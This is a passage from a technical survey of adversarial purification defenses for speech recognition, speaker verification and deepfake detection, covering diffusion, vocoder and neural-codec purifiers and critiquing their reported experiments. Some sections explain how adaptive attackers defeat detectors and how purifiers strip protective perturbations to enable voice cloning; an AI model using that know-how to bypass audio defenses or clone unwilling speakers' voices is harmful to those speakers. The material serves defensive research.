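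WavePurifier's purification is hierarchical, meaning its strength depends on frequency. The diffusion model purifies each window three times, using a different number of steps each time. WavePurifier then keeps the band below 2 kHz from one result, 2–4 kHz from another and everything above 4 kHz from the third. Guo and colleagues argue that no single strength suits all bands, because recognizers rely mostly on the low frequencies and an attack on a waveform spreads unevenly over the spectrum.

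They also offer a proof that exactly one number of steps is best. They add the distance between the clean and attacked recordings after noising, which shrinks with more noise, to Nie and colleagues' upper bound on the distance between the purified and clean recordings, which grows. To show that the sum has a minimum, they draw two curves with the constant in the growing term set to 0.1. In Nie and colleagues' bound, that constant is more than the square root of twice the number of values, or over 360 for one window. With a constant that large, the growing term rises faster than the other falls from the first step, so the sum is smallest with no purification at all, and the choice of steps rests on experiments rather than on the proof.

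When all bands got the same strength, 40 steps worked best. (The schedule differs from DiffWave's, so the step counts are not comparable with AudioPure's.) Guo and colleagues then held the top band at 40 and tried every combination from 40 to 60 steps in the other two. For general use they chose 56 steps for the lowest band and 40 for the others, and they concluded that low frequencies need stronger purification. However, they never tried fewer than 40 steps in any band, so their search could not have shown the opposite. For two of the three attacks, the best value for the middle band was 40 or 41, at or next to the bottom of the range, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

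WavePurifier was tested on 100 recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, each about five seconds long. Each recording was paired with a target command and attacked in three ways: with Carlini and Wagner's method, with the masking attack of Qin and colleagues, and with SpecPatch, which uses a spectrogram patch designed to work across different sentences and surroundings. After purification, the average character error rates were about 10%, 5% and 20%, respectively. A sentence counted as recovered if its transcript had a character error rate below 25%. By this measure, WavePurifier recovered 98%, 100% and 100% of the sentences, while signal filters and noise reduction recovered at most 64%.

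WavePurifier also had lower error rates than AudioPure's waveform and spectrogram purifiers, but its band-by-band design may not be the only reason. Before the final noise reduction, the character error rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack was 21% even with the steps tuned for that attack, and the noise reduction roughly halved it. The search for the best steps also seems to have used the same 300 attacked recordings as the comparison, and none of the attacks was designed to counter the purifier.

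### Keeping the speaker recognizable

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) introduced DAP, the first diffusion purifier for speaker verification. DAP takes and returns a waveform, using DiffWave's architecture, but its diffusion model is also conditioned on a spectrogram of the recording. The spectrogram can indicate which sounds belong to the recording, so the model need not rely on what speech is usually like. Bai, Zhang and Li trained it on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity interviews and other online videos.

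They tested DAP on 1,000 pairs of recordings from the related VoxCeleb1 against two iterative attacks, PGD with an L2 budget and the basic iterative method (BIM) with an L∞ budget. The table gives equal error rates in percent. Without a defense, the rates are far above 50% because the attacks make impostors score higher than genuine speakers.

| Defense | Clean | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
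| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.005 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| DAP, 1,000 training iterations | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| DAP, 80,000 training iterations | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

Longer training reduced the harm DAP did to clean speech but doubled the error rate under PGD. Adding noise alone did about as well as the briefly trained DAP, but DAP's output sounded better. On PESQ, a computed estimate of perceived quality that runs up to about 4.5, speech purified by DAP scored 3.1 and speech with added noise scored 1.6. Five listeners heard no difference from the original in 52% of DAP's outputs, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%. Speaker verification doesn't require audio that sounds good, so the case for DAP is strongest where a person or another program will also use the recording.

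Descriptions of DAP disagree about whether it adds noise to the incoming recording and whether its training data included adversarial examples. According to the 2023 paper, DAP adds noise and then removes it, and its training data included adversarial examples made with PGD. Three years later, Bai and colleagues, with the same first author, agreed about the training data but wrote that DAP runs the reverse process directly on the attacked recording, without adding noise first.

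The original paper's description should remain the definition of the method, but its numbers leave some doubt about what the experiments did. The paper lists six noise variances for purification, rising to 0.35, but does not state how many of these steps were applied. Applying all six would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7, almost 30 times AudioPure's, which would mask the speech. The model would then have to regenerate the waveform from the spectrogram, which lacks phase. Yet the purified waveforms followed the originals closely, with about 14 times as much energy in the speech as in the error. The experiments must have used far less noise than the full schedule, or none, as the later paper reports.

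Training on attacked recordings also gives up one of purification's advantages, that the defender need not know the attack in advance. The weaker result under PGD, even though PGD was the attack used in training, suggests that this training helped little.

DAP has two direct successors, both from 2024, which Bai and colleagues describe briefly. The two-stage version purifies a mel spectrogram instead of the waveform, then uses a vocoder to generate the waveform. This is faster, but the vocoder lowers the audio quality. The text-guided version adds text to the diffusion model's conditioning. This makes sense for speaker verification, because an attack on the speaker's identity doesn't need to alter the words. However, a person or a speech recognizer has to supply the text.

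*MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines text conditioning with masking. It hides parts of the mel spectrogram and has a diffusion model fill them in. With 10% of the spectrogram hidden, it detected 94% of attacked recordings at a false alarm rate of 1%. But it purified speech poorly, with an equal error rate of 18% on the reconstructed speech.

Stopping an impostor is also easier than recovering the original speaker. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) puts a diffusion purifier in front of a system that reads text aloud in the voice of a sample recording. Two attacks that made the system use a different speaker's voice succeeded 99.5% and 100% of the time without the purifier, and 0.4% and 2.3% with it. The defense success rates, which count a result only if it matches the original speaker, rose by less, 91 and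 84 points. In the remaining cases, the purified recording could resemble a third person instead of the original speaker or the attacker's target, which parallels the garbled transcripts in Kühne and colleagues' work. More diffusion steps eventually worsened the match with the original speaker, especially quickly for clean recordings, so the defense adds a classifier before the purifier to tell normal recordings from attacked ones.

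### Choosing the strength for each recording

All the purifiers so far use the same strength for every input, although most inputs are clean and attacks vary in size. Sample-specific noise injection, a method from 2025, estimates from the recording itself how much noise to add. It relies on a quantity called the score, which a diffusion model provides almost for free:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

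The score points in the direction where the probability density of noised clean data rises fastest. Its magnitude tends to be large for inputs that are unlike clean data, so the purifier adds more noise when the magnitude is larger. When Bai and colleagues added this rule to AudioPure for speaker verification, it did no better than one fixed diffusion step.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) takes the signal from the protected model instead. That model's task is to tell human speech from synthetic speech, and the attacker perturbs a synthetic recording so that it passes as human. Purification is especially risky here because a diffusion model trained on human speech may remove the small flaws that reveal a recording as synthetic, which would help the attacker.

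Their purifier, DGAP, therefore uses a diffusion model fine-tuned on both human and synthetic speech. Like WavePurifier, it takes 256 × 256 spectrogram windows, has no conditioning, and reuses the original phase to produce a waveform. For a recording $v$, the detector gives a score $s(v)$, which is higher the more human the recording seems. DGAP purifies the recording lightly to get $\hat{v}$ and measures how far the score falls:

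$$d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat{v})$$

Attacks are fragile, so an attacked recording's score usually drops sharply, while an ordinary recording's score barely changes. If $d(v)$ exceeds a threshold set from unattacked recordings, DGAP purifies the original recording again, much more strongly, and runs the detector on the result. Otherwise, it runs the detector on the original recording.

Kayhan and Yan tested this on the ASVspoof 2019 dataset with three public detectors and three attacks: PGD with an L∞ budget, PGD with an L2 budget, and Carlini–Wagner. The test set had 600 synthetic recordings and 600 human ones. The table gives equal error rates in percent, first without attacks and then averaged over the three attacks.

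| Defense | AASIST | RawGAT-ST | Res-TSSDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 52.6 | 1.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 48.7 |
| Same strength for all recordings | 4.1 / 8.4 | 3.2 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 25.2 |
| WavePurifier's frequency bands | 3.8 / 9.3 | 3.5 / 8.2 | 4.3 / 23.7 |
| DGAP | 1.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 18.8 |

DGAP roughly halved the error rate under attack for two detectors, and did little harm to results without attacks. Splitting the spectrogram into bands made almost no difference. This is a different task from speech recognition, but it adds to the doubt about how much the bands contributed in WavePurifier. (Qiben Yan worked on both methods.)

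The gain comes mostly from the recordings that DGAP leaves alone. In one comparison on the AASIST detector under the L∞ attack, applying the strong setting to every recording gave an equal error rate of 24%, while applying it only to flagged recordings gave 9%. The flagged recordings got the same treatment in both cases, so the difference must come from the unflagged ones. Most of those are human speech, which strong purification would have made harder to recognize as human.

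The method depends on the threshold, which an informed attacker can target. Kayhan and Yan ran an adaptive attack that tried to fool the detector while keeping $d(v)$ small. DGAP then flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, compared with over 90% before. The equal error rate rose to 25% on AASIST and 13% on RawGAT-ST. Simply rounding the samples gave a lower rate on AASIST, 17%. The adaptive attack ran for only 20 iterations, and Kayhan and Yan note that a longer attack could do more damage.

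### Stripping protection from voice recordings

People who post recordings online can also use perturbations for protection, by adding a small one computed to make voice-cloning systems imitate the wrong voice. Someone who wants to clone the voice can then use a purifier to try to remove the perturbation. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this protection mostly does not survive purification.

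Their test used 25 speakers from LibriSpeech, six cloning systems and three protection methods. They counted how often a speaker verification system accepted the cloned speech as the real speaker. The table gives the average acceptance rates in percent for two verification systems.

| Purifier | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 16 | 11 / 11 | 4 / 4 |
| DualPure | 4 / 1 | 12 / 9 | 11 / 12 |
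| WavePurifier | 30 / 29 | 54 / 51 | 42 / 39 |
| AudioPure | 40 / 45 | 73 / 78 | 66 / 71 |
| Purification and refinement | 66 / 76 | 75 / 86 | 72 / 83 |

DualPure (Tan et al., 2024) applies diffusion to the waveform and the frequency representation together. Recordings protected with AntiFake were less useful for cloning after DualPure than without purification. AudioPure beat WavePurifier for cloning, whereas Guo and colleagues found the reverse for transcription, so a purifier that keeps words readable does not necessarily keep a voice recognizable.

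Fan and colleagues looked for the reason in the speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers a cloning system uses to describe a voice. AudioPure and WavePurifier brought the embeddings of each speaker's recordings back together, which shows that they weakened the perturbation. But both purifiers also moved the embeddings of different speakers closer to one another and farther from those of the clean recordings. Fan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion without conditioning, which leaves some of the perturbation when it runs for few steps and replaces individual detail with typical speech when it runs for many.

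Their own method adds a second stage to repair this distortion. The first stage is DiffWave, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and works like AudioPure. The second is a diffusion model that works on spectrograms with phase included and outputs the final waveform. It is conditioned on the purified recording and a rough sketch of the words. To make the sketch, an alignment program matches a transcript to the audio, and the method fills in the average spectrum of each phoneme, or speech sound, at the right time. As in text-guided purification, the reasoning is that the perturbation targets the voice and should leave the words unchanged. For training, they purified clean LibriSpeech recordings and trained the second model to recover the originals. Unlike DAP, the method needs no adversarial examples.

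Across all three protection methods, adding the second stage raised acceptance from 60% and 65% to 71% and 82%, respectively. Most of the gain came from the refinement itself, since leaving out the phonemes lowered acceptance by only two to three points. Adding more steps to the first stage instead did not produce the same gain, and beyond a certain point it made the clones worse.

This is good evidence that earlier purifiers distort voices, since the second model was trained only to undo a purifier's damage and its training data contained no perturbations. But distortion may not be the whole explanation. Used without the first stage, the refinement model still doubled acceptance against AntiFake, to 32% and 34%, so it evidently removes some of the perturbation too. It also added 26 and 31 points against AntiFake but only 2 and 8 against AttackVC, whereas a model that only repaired damage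 from the first stage should help about equally against every protection method. Some of the apparent distortion after AudioPure is therefore probably perturbation that AudioPure failed to remove.

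## Resynthesis from a mel spectrogram with a vocoder

A diffusion purifier alters the incoming recording, while a vocoder purifier reduces it to a mel spectrogram and generates a new waveform from the spectrogram alone. Only the parts of a perturbation that the spectrogram preserves can reach the protected model through a vocoder purifier.

### What the mel spectrogram keeps

The purifier cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and computes the strength and phase of each frequency in each window, an operation called the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). It keeps the strengths and drops the phases. Then it sums neighboring frequencies into mel bands and takes logarithms:

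$$m(x) = \log\big(B\,|\mathrm{STFT}(x)|\big), \qquad \hat{x} = G(m(x), z)$$

Here $B$ is a fixed matrix that sums frequencies into bands, $G$ is the vocoder, and $z$ is random noise, which some vocoders take as a second input.

A mel spectrogram discards the phases and how energy is divided among the frequencies inside each band. A typical vocoder uses 80 bands and 50-millisecond windows, with a new window every 12.5 milliseconds. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, such a window separates about 400 frequencies, so each band merges five on average, and the high bands, which are wider, merge many more.

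One second of audio has 16,000 samples but only 80 × 80 = 6,400 mel values. Small changes to the waveform affect the mel values almost linearly, so the waveform can change in at least 9,600 independent directions while the spectrogram stays nearly the same. Resynthesis erases any perturbation that lies entirely in those directions. But up to 6,400 other directions do change the spectrogram, and a perturbation along just one of them may be enough for an attack.

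### How a perturbation comes back

Many speech models begin by computing mel features of their own. Suppose that a vocoder were perfect, so that its output had exactly the mel spectrogram it received, and that the protected model $F$ read the same features. For an attacked recording $x+\delta$,

$$F(m(\hat{x})) = F(m(x+\delta))$$

and the model would give the attacker's answer. A perfect vocoder would therefore offer no protection at all. Any protection has to come from a mismatch: the vocoder makes errors, its random input varies, or the model computes its features with different windows and bands.

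*WaveGuard* relies on such errors, arguing that estimating the missing strengths and phases distorts the audio enough to change the features the recognizer computes from it. This is plausible if the attacker ignores the resynthesis, but an attacker who knows the vocoder can look for a perturbation that still works despite its errors.

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 clean recordings with their attacked versions and found that the perturbations appear in the mel bands, mostly the low ones. The paper then tested MelGAN, a neural vocoder with no random input, in front of the recognizer DeepSpeech 2. Under a 100-iteration PGD attack with an L2 budget of 1.5, the word error rate was 88% without a defense and 84% with MelGAN, which is close to what the argument predicts for a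 faithful vocoder.

When Mehlman and colleagues added noise to the mel values before resynthesis with MelGAN, the error rate fell to 52%. Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder with a random input, did better still. In a separate test on fewer recordings, it cut the error rate from 86% to 39%, and adding noise to the mel values gave no further gain. They suggest that the random input changes the attacker's gradients at every iteration. But an attacker can average gradients over several random draws, and averaging over five raised the error rate of MelGAN with noise from 52% to 63%. Mehlman and colleagues report no such test for Parallel WaveGAN, so some of its advantage may come from an attack that did not average gradients.

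### Griffin–Lim and Parallel WaveGAN

Griffin–Lim is an older algorithm that needs no training. To invert a mel spectrogram, a program first estimates the full spectrogram with an approximate inverse of $B$. Griffin–Lim then starts from an initial guess of the phases, converts the result to a waveform, and computes that waveform's spectrogram. It keeps the new phases, restores the estimated strengths, and repeats. The phases gradually become consistent with the strengths, but the speech usually sounds somewhat distorted.

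*WaveGuard* inverts mel spectrograms in this way and flags a recording if resynthesis changes its transcript too much. To test the detector, its attacker looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the recognizer output a target sentence $\tau$ both before and after the resynthesis $g$, by minimizing

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \ell(x+\delta,\tau) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\tau)$$

where $\ell$ is the recognizer's loss. The attack ran for 5,000 iterations on each of 100 recordings.

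Without a defense, the attacker needed a peak change averaging 81 levels in a 16-bit file. With mel resynthesis and a limit of 500 levels (about 0.015 on the scale from −1 to 1), no resynthesized recording produced the exact target, and the detector ranked an attacked recording as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time. Detection fell to chance only when the limit was 4,000 levels. The perturbations then averaged 2,461 levels, compared with 342 when downsampling failed. They were about 15 dB below the speech and easy to hear.

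These figures are good evidence that the mel bottleneck makes it harder to force the recognizer to output a chosen sentence, but the same resynthesis would probably work less well as a purifier than it did here. The attacker here had to fool the recognizer twice with one perturbation. A purifier passes on only the rebuilt audio, so an attacker could drop the middle term and fool the recognizer only once.

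A neural vocoder learns from recordings how to fill in the missing detail. Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Parallel WaveGAN*, described one that turns Gaussian noise as long as the waveform into speech in a single pass, with the mel spectrogram steering the result. They trained it against a second network, the discriminator $D$, which learns to output 1 for real speech and 0 for generated speech. Leaving out averages over the training data, the generator minimizes

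$$L_G = L_{\mathrm{STFT}} + 4\,\big(1 - D(G(m,z))\big)^2$$

The first term compares the strength of each frequency in the generated and real speech, using windows of 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds. Listeners rated speech from the version trained with all three window lengths 4.1 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for a version trained with only one and 4.5 for real recordings. The first term doesn't depend on phase, so the vocoder can produce a waveform that sounds right but differs from the original at nearly every sample.

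The two loss terms may have opposite effects when the input is attacked. The first rewards reproducing the energy in the spectrogram, which now includes energy from the perturbation, while the second rewards natural speech and might lead the vocoder to smooth the perturbation away. But Yamamoto and colleagues built the vocoder for text-to-speech and trained it without attacked recordings, so neither term determines how it handles attacked speech.

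Later vocoders such as HiFi-GAN, BigVGAN and Vocos use other network designs to generate waveforms from acoustic features. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) uses them to test whether an inaudible watermark survives resynthesis. An attacker also wants a small signal to survive the vocoder.

### Identifying one of 40 speakers

The best-known result for a vocoder purifier comes from Joshi and colleagues. Their task was to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers (20 men and 20 women) was speaking in each of 1,283 test recordings. The speaker model's input is 80 log-mel bands, so a perturbation can return in the way described above.

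They compared four defenses that process the input:

- **Added noise.** They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the waveform, after retraining the speaker model to tolerate noise.
- **Defense-GAN.** They blend its output with the original spectrogram.
- **A variational autoencoder.** It compresses the spectrogram into a short random code and decodes it again. They retrained the speaker model on its output.
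- **Parallel WaveGAN.** They trained it on VoxCeleb2 and left the speaker model as it was.

Averaged over 12 attacks, accuracy was 93% with noise followed by the vocoder and 52% with no defense. The undefended average is that high because single-step attacks and a perturbation transferred from another model did limited damage, so the iterative attacks are more informative. In the table, BIM is the iterative L∞ attack, and all figures are accuracy in percent. "Exact" means the attacker computed gradients through the defense itself, and "approximated" means the attacker used a simpler stand-in for it.

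| Defense | Gradients | Clean | BIM 0.001 | BIM 0.01 | BIM 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner | Mean of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | 100.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
| Defense-GAN | approximated | 95.9 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| Autoencoder | exact | 99.4 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 61.8 |
| Noise | exact | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| Vocoder | approximated | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
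| Vocoder | exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 58.7 |
| Noise, then vocoder | approximated | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| Noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 92.8 | 76.4 |

The 93% figure was measured against an attacker who approximated the gradients. The vocoder did slightly better against that attacker without the noise. When the attacker had exact gradients, the vocoder's accuracy under a BIM attack of 0.01 fell from 99.5% to 0.8%.

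Adding noise brought most of that back, but the vocoder seems to contribute little to the combination. Under exact gradients, noise alone averaged 76.0% and noise with the vocoder 76.4%. Noise alone was 11 points better at a budget of 0.01, and it was also better on clean speech. The vocoder helped mainly against the loudest single-step attacks. Joshi and colleagues call the combination their most effective defense, but the vocoder alone has a higher average against approximated gradients.

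The result under approximated gradients also depends on how many iterations the attack runs. The BIM attacks in the table ran for seven. When Joshi and colleagues ran BIM and PGD for 50 and 100 iterations with approximated gradients, the vocoder alone stayed above 99%, but noise with the vocoder dropped to between 70% and 78%. It's odd that adding a defense hurt so much, and they don't explain it.

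The vocoder's training data also affected accuracy. Under approximated BIM attacks of 0.1, accuracy was 64% with a public Parallel WaveGAN trained on the Arctic speech collection and 97% with the one trained on VoxCeleb2. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of speakers and recording conditions in VoxCeleb2.

### Recovering a sentence

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, put the same kind of vocoder in front of two recognizers, DeepSpeech 2 and the newer Espresso Transformer. They attacked 100 LibriSpeech sentences with seven-iteration PGD and with the masking attack of Qin and colleagues, which tries to make the recognizer output a chosen sentence. The table gives word error rates in percent. The last column measures the error against the attacker's sentence, so a low value means the attack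 worked. Rates can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

| Recognizer | Vocoder | Clean | PGD 0.001 | PGD 0.01 | Masking attack, true text | Masking attack, target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | none | 10.9 | 46.4 | 97.5 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech 2 | hidden | 14.1 | 16.0 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | hidden | 17.0 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
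| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | known | 17.5 | 44.2 | 76.7 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Espresso | none | 4.4 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Espresso | hidden | 5.3 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
| Espresso, noise-trained | hidden | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

When the vocoder was hidden from the attacker, it completely prevented the target sentence from being transcribed and recovered much of the true one. The lowest error rate was 15.8%, for an Espresso model trained on noisy speech. That is three times the model's error rate on clean speech, but it still got most words right.

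When the attacker knew the vocoder, the recognizer again lost the true sentence, with an error rate of 97.6%, but the target sentence still did not appear. *WaveGuard* found the same difficulty with Griffin–Lim. An attacker has to place many specific sounds in the mel spectrogram to force a particular sentence, while almost any damage will spoil the transcript. However, the attack by Żelasko and colleagues ran for only about 125 iterations on DeepSpeech 2, and a longer one might have been more effective. They left Espresso out of this test because it required too much computation, so nobody knows whether the better recognizer would have resisted the attack.

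Vocoder resynthesis raises the error rate on clean speech less when the recognizer has been trained on vocoded speech. When Żelasko and colleagues trained DeepSpeech 2 on resynthesized recordings with added noise, its error rate on clean speech passed through the vocoder fell from 17.0% to 11.3%, nearly the undefended level. Such retraining might also help under attack. Mehlman and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on a mixture of resynthesized and clean speech, and with Parallel WaveGAN its error rate was 42% under 100 iterations of PGD with a budget of 0.01. In the experiment by Żelasko and colleagues, the error rate reached 77% after only seven iterations at the same budget. The setups differ in other ways too, so the retraining is only a likely reason for the gap. Retraining also makes a purifier less convenient, since a purifier can otherwise be added without changing the recognizer.

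### Speaker verification

Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind AudioPure, wrote in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* that vocoders do not work as a direct defense for speaker verification. They used vocoders to detect attacks instead.

Their detector computes the verification score $s$ of a recording, resynthesizes the recording, and computes the new score $s'$. It flags the recording as attacked if $|s - s'|$ exceeds a threshold. The designer uses only genuine recordings to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

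Wu, Hsu and colleagues tested this on the 37,720 pairs of the VoxCeleb1 test set, using BIM attacks with budgets of 5 to 20, apparently measured in 16-bit sample levels. The attacker did not account for the vocoder. The first three columns of figures give equal error rates after resynthesis, and the last three give the share of attacks detected at a false alarm rate of 1%, all in percent.

| Resynthesis | Error, clean | Error, budget 5 | Error, budget 10 | Detected, budget 5 | Detected, budget 10 | Detected, budget 20 |
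|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 74.0 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| Griffin–Lim, full spectrogram | 3.9 | 39.5 | 66.7 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Griffin–Lim, mel spectrogram | 3.8 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 56.1 | 75.0 | 88.0 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.4 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 81.6 | 94.8 | 98.9 |

Resynthesis weakens the attacks considerably. At an attack budget of 5, Parallel WaveGAN cut the error rate from 74% to 30%. But 30% is still about nine times the rate on clean speech, and too high to be useful for checking identities.

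Detecting an attack requires a smaller change in the score than blocking it does. Suppose the system accepts scores above 0.4, and an attack raises an impostor's score from 0.1 to 0.8. If resynthesis lowers the score to 0.5, the system still accepts the impostor, so purification has failed. But the score has dropped by 0.3, and if resynthesis changes genuine scores by only a few hundredths, the attack is easy to detect.

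The comparison with Griffin–Lim suggests that the purification comes mostly from discarding information. Griffin–Lim on the full spectrogram, which loses only the phases, already provided most of the benefit at a budget of 5. Wu, Hsu and colleagues argue that a neural vocoder purifies because it has learned what genuine speech is like and pulls attacked speech back toward it. If so, it should purify better than Griffin–Lim, which has learned nothing, yet Griffin–Lim on mel spectrograms gave slightly lower error rates at budgets of 5 and 10. The learned vocoder reproduces speech more faithfully, so it disturbs the scores of genuine speech less. This allows a lower threshold and explains its clear lead in detection.

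That lead partly depends on the vocoder's training data. Wu, Hsu and colleagues trained their vocoder on a separate part of VoxCeleb1, the source of the test recordings. A version trained on a different collection in six languages detected 89% of attacks at a budget of 10, compared with 95% for the VoxCeleb1 version.

Detection is weakest for the quietest attacks. At a budget of 5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a low rate that might suit a busy service, the better vocoder caught only 69% of attacks. Without a defense, attacks of that size were enough to raise the equal error rate to 74%.

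### Why the findings differ

In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the vocoder kept accuracy at 92% or higher under approximated BIM attacks as large as 0.2. In Wu, Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the error rate with the vocoder was 52% under attacks limited to 10 levels, or about 0.0003. The attacker in the Wu and Hsu experiments also knew less, so attacker knowledge alone can't explain the gap.

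Wu, Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Identification among 40 known people is easier to defend because the right speaker only has to outscore 39 others, and Joshi and colleagues had tuned their model to those people. Verification compares voices the model wasn't trained on, using a fixed threshold. This probably explains some of the difference, but identification accuracy fell to 0.8% under attacks with exact gradients, so identification is not that much easier to defend.

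A weak attack better explains the rest. The usual approximation treats the defense as if it returned its input unchanged, but a vocoder's output does not line up with its input sample by sample. *WaveGuard* reports that this approximation failed against mel resynthesis, while gradients through a working copy of the process succeeded with larger perturbations. The attacker in Wu, Hsu and colleagues' study ignored the vocoder and used correct gradients for the speaker model, which may have produced a stronger perturbation than a poor approximation of the defense would have. Joshi and colleagues did not run this simple attack, and running it on the 40 speakers would test the explanation.

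The two groups agree when they study the same task. Joshi and colleagues also tested verification, with exact gradients. Parallel WaveGAN lowered the equal error rate from 49% to 24% under a BIM attack of 0.0001 but had no effect at 0.001. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before the vocoder lowered the rate at 0.001 to 28%, but raised it on clean speech from 3% to 21%.

Attacks on speaker identity may be hard to undo in general. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that methods with no knowledge of the attack could weaken its effect but not restore the original speech. Even networks trained on pairs of clean and attacked recordings hardly reduced perturbations from iterative attacks. Near-complete removal required training the remover together with the network that made the perturbations, and a real attacker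 would not cooperate with that training.

### Better vocoders and informed attackers

If purification comes from lost information, a more faithful vocoder could be a worse defense. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) later reported a result consistent with this. At an attack budget of 15 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector using Parallel WaveGAN caught 94% of attacks, while one using the newer HiFi-GAN caught 79%. The best neural codec, which passes the audio through discrete codes, caught 98%. HiFi-GAN may have caught fewer attacks because it removes less of the perturbation or because it disturbs genuine speech more, since either would bring the detector's scores for genuine and adversarial speech closer together.

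HiFi-GAN is still used for resynthesis. Bai and colleagues' masking detector, MDD, uses it to turn the repaired spectrogram into a waveform, then compares scores as Wu, Hsu and colleagues did.

Wu, Hsu and colleagues left to future work the case of an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker would add a loss term that keeps $s$ and $s'$ close, much as the attacker in *WaveGuard* forced the two transcripts to agree. This kind of attack has worked against DGAP, the deepfake defense that also measures how far a score moves.

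## Resynthesis through a neural audio codec

A neural codec purifier also rebuilds the waveform from a compact description, but it uses a list of whole numbers instead of a mel spectrogram. A mel spectrogram's values are continuous, so even a tiny perturbation shifts them slightly. But if a perturbation changes none of the codec's whole numbers, the decoder produces the same waveform as it would from the clean recording.

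### Encoder, codebooks and decoder

*SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) described a design that later codecs build on. It has an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder, all trained together. The encoder turns every 320 samples into a vector, a short list of numbers, which gives 75 vectors per second at 24 kHz. The quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training, so only the entry's number needs storing. The decoder looks up the entries and generates a waveform from them, much as a vocoder does from a mel spectrogram.

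One codebook is not enough for good sound. At 6 kilobits per second (kbps), each vector gets 80 bits, and a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries to use them. Residual vector quantization uses several small codebooks in a row instead. The first gives a rough approximation, the second approximates the error that the first left over, and so on. If $r_0$ is the encoder's vector and $e_k$ the entry of codebook $k$ nearest to $r_{k-1}$, then

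$$r_k = r_{k-1} - e_k, \qquad \hat{x} = G(e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_N)$$

where $G$ is the decoder and $N$ the number of codebooks. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries store only 8,192 vectors but offer 2⁸⁰ combinations.

Zeghidour and colleagues used a random number of codebooks for each training example, so the same codec still works if the user drops the later ones. Each of its codebooks adds 0.75 kbps. The number of codebooks therefore sets the purification strength, like the purification step of a diffusion purifier, except that a lower number purifies more strongly.

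### A change that vanishes and a change that grows

Suppose the encoder's output for one frame is a single number. The first codebook contains −1, 0 and 1, and the second contains −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The clean recording gives 0.80, and two perturbed versions give 0.83 and 0.86.

| Encoder output | First entry | Left over | Second entry | Sum sent to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
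| 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.86 | 1 | −0.14 | 0 | 1.0 |

The codec removes the change of 0.03. The change of 0.06 crosses the boundary at −0.15, halfway between two entries of the second codebook. The decoder's input therefore shifts by 0.3, five times the original perturbation.

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. A change of 0.06 the other way, to 0.74, would have had no effect. Random noise pushes the encoder's output in an arbitrary direction, while an attacker can look for one that moves it across a boundary. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) presents an attack that does this by shifting the encoder's output before quantization, so that the codes change wherever the output crosses a boundary.

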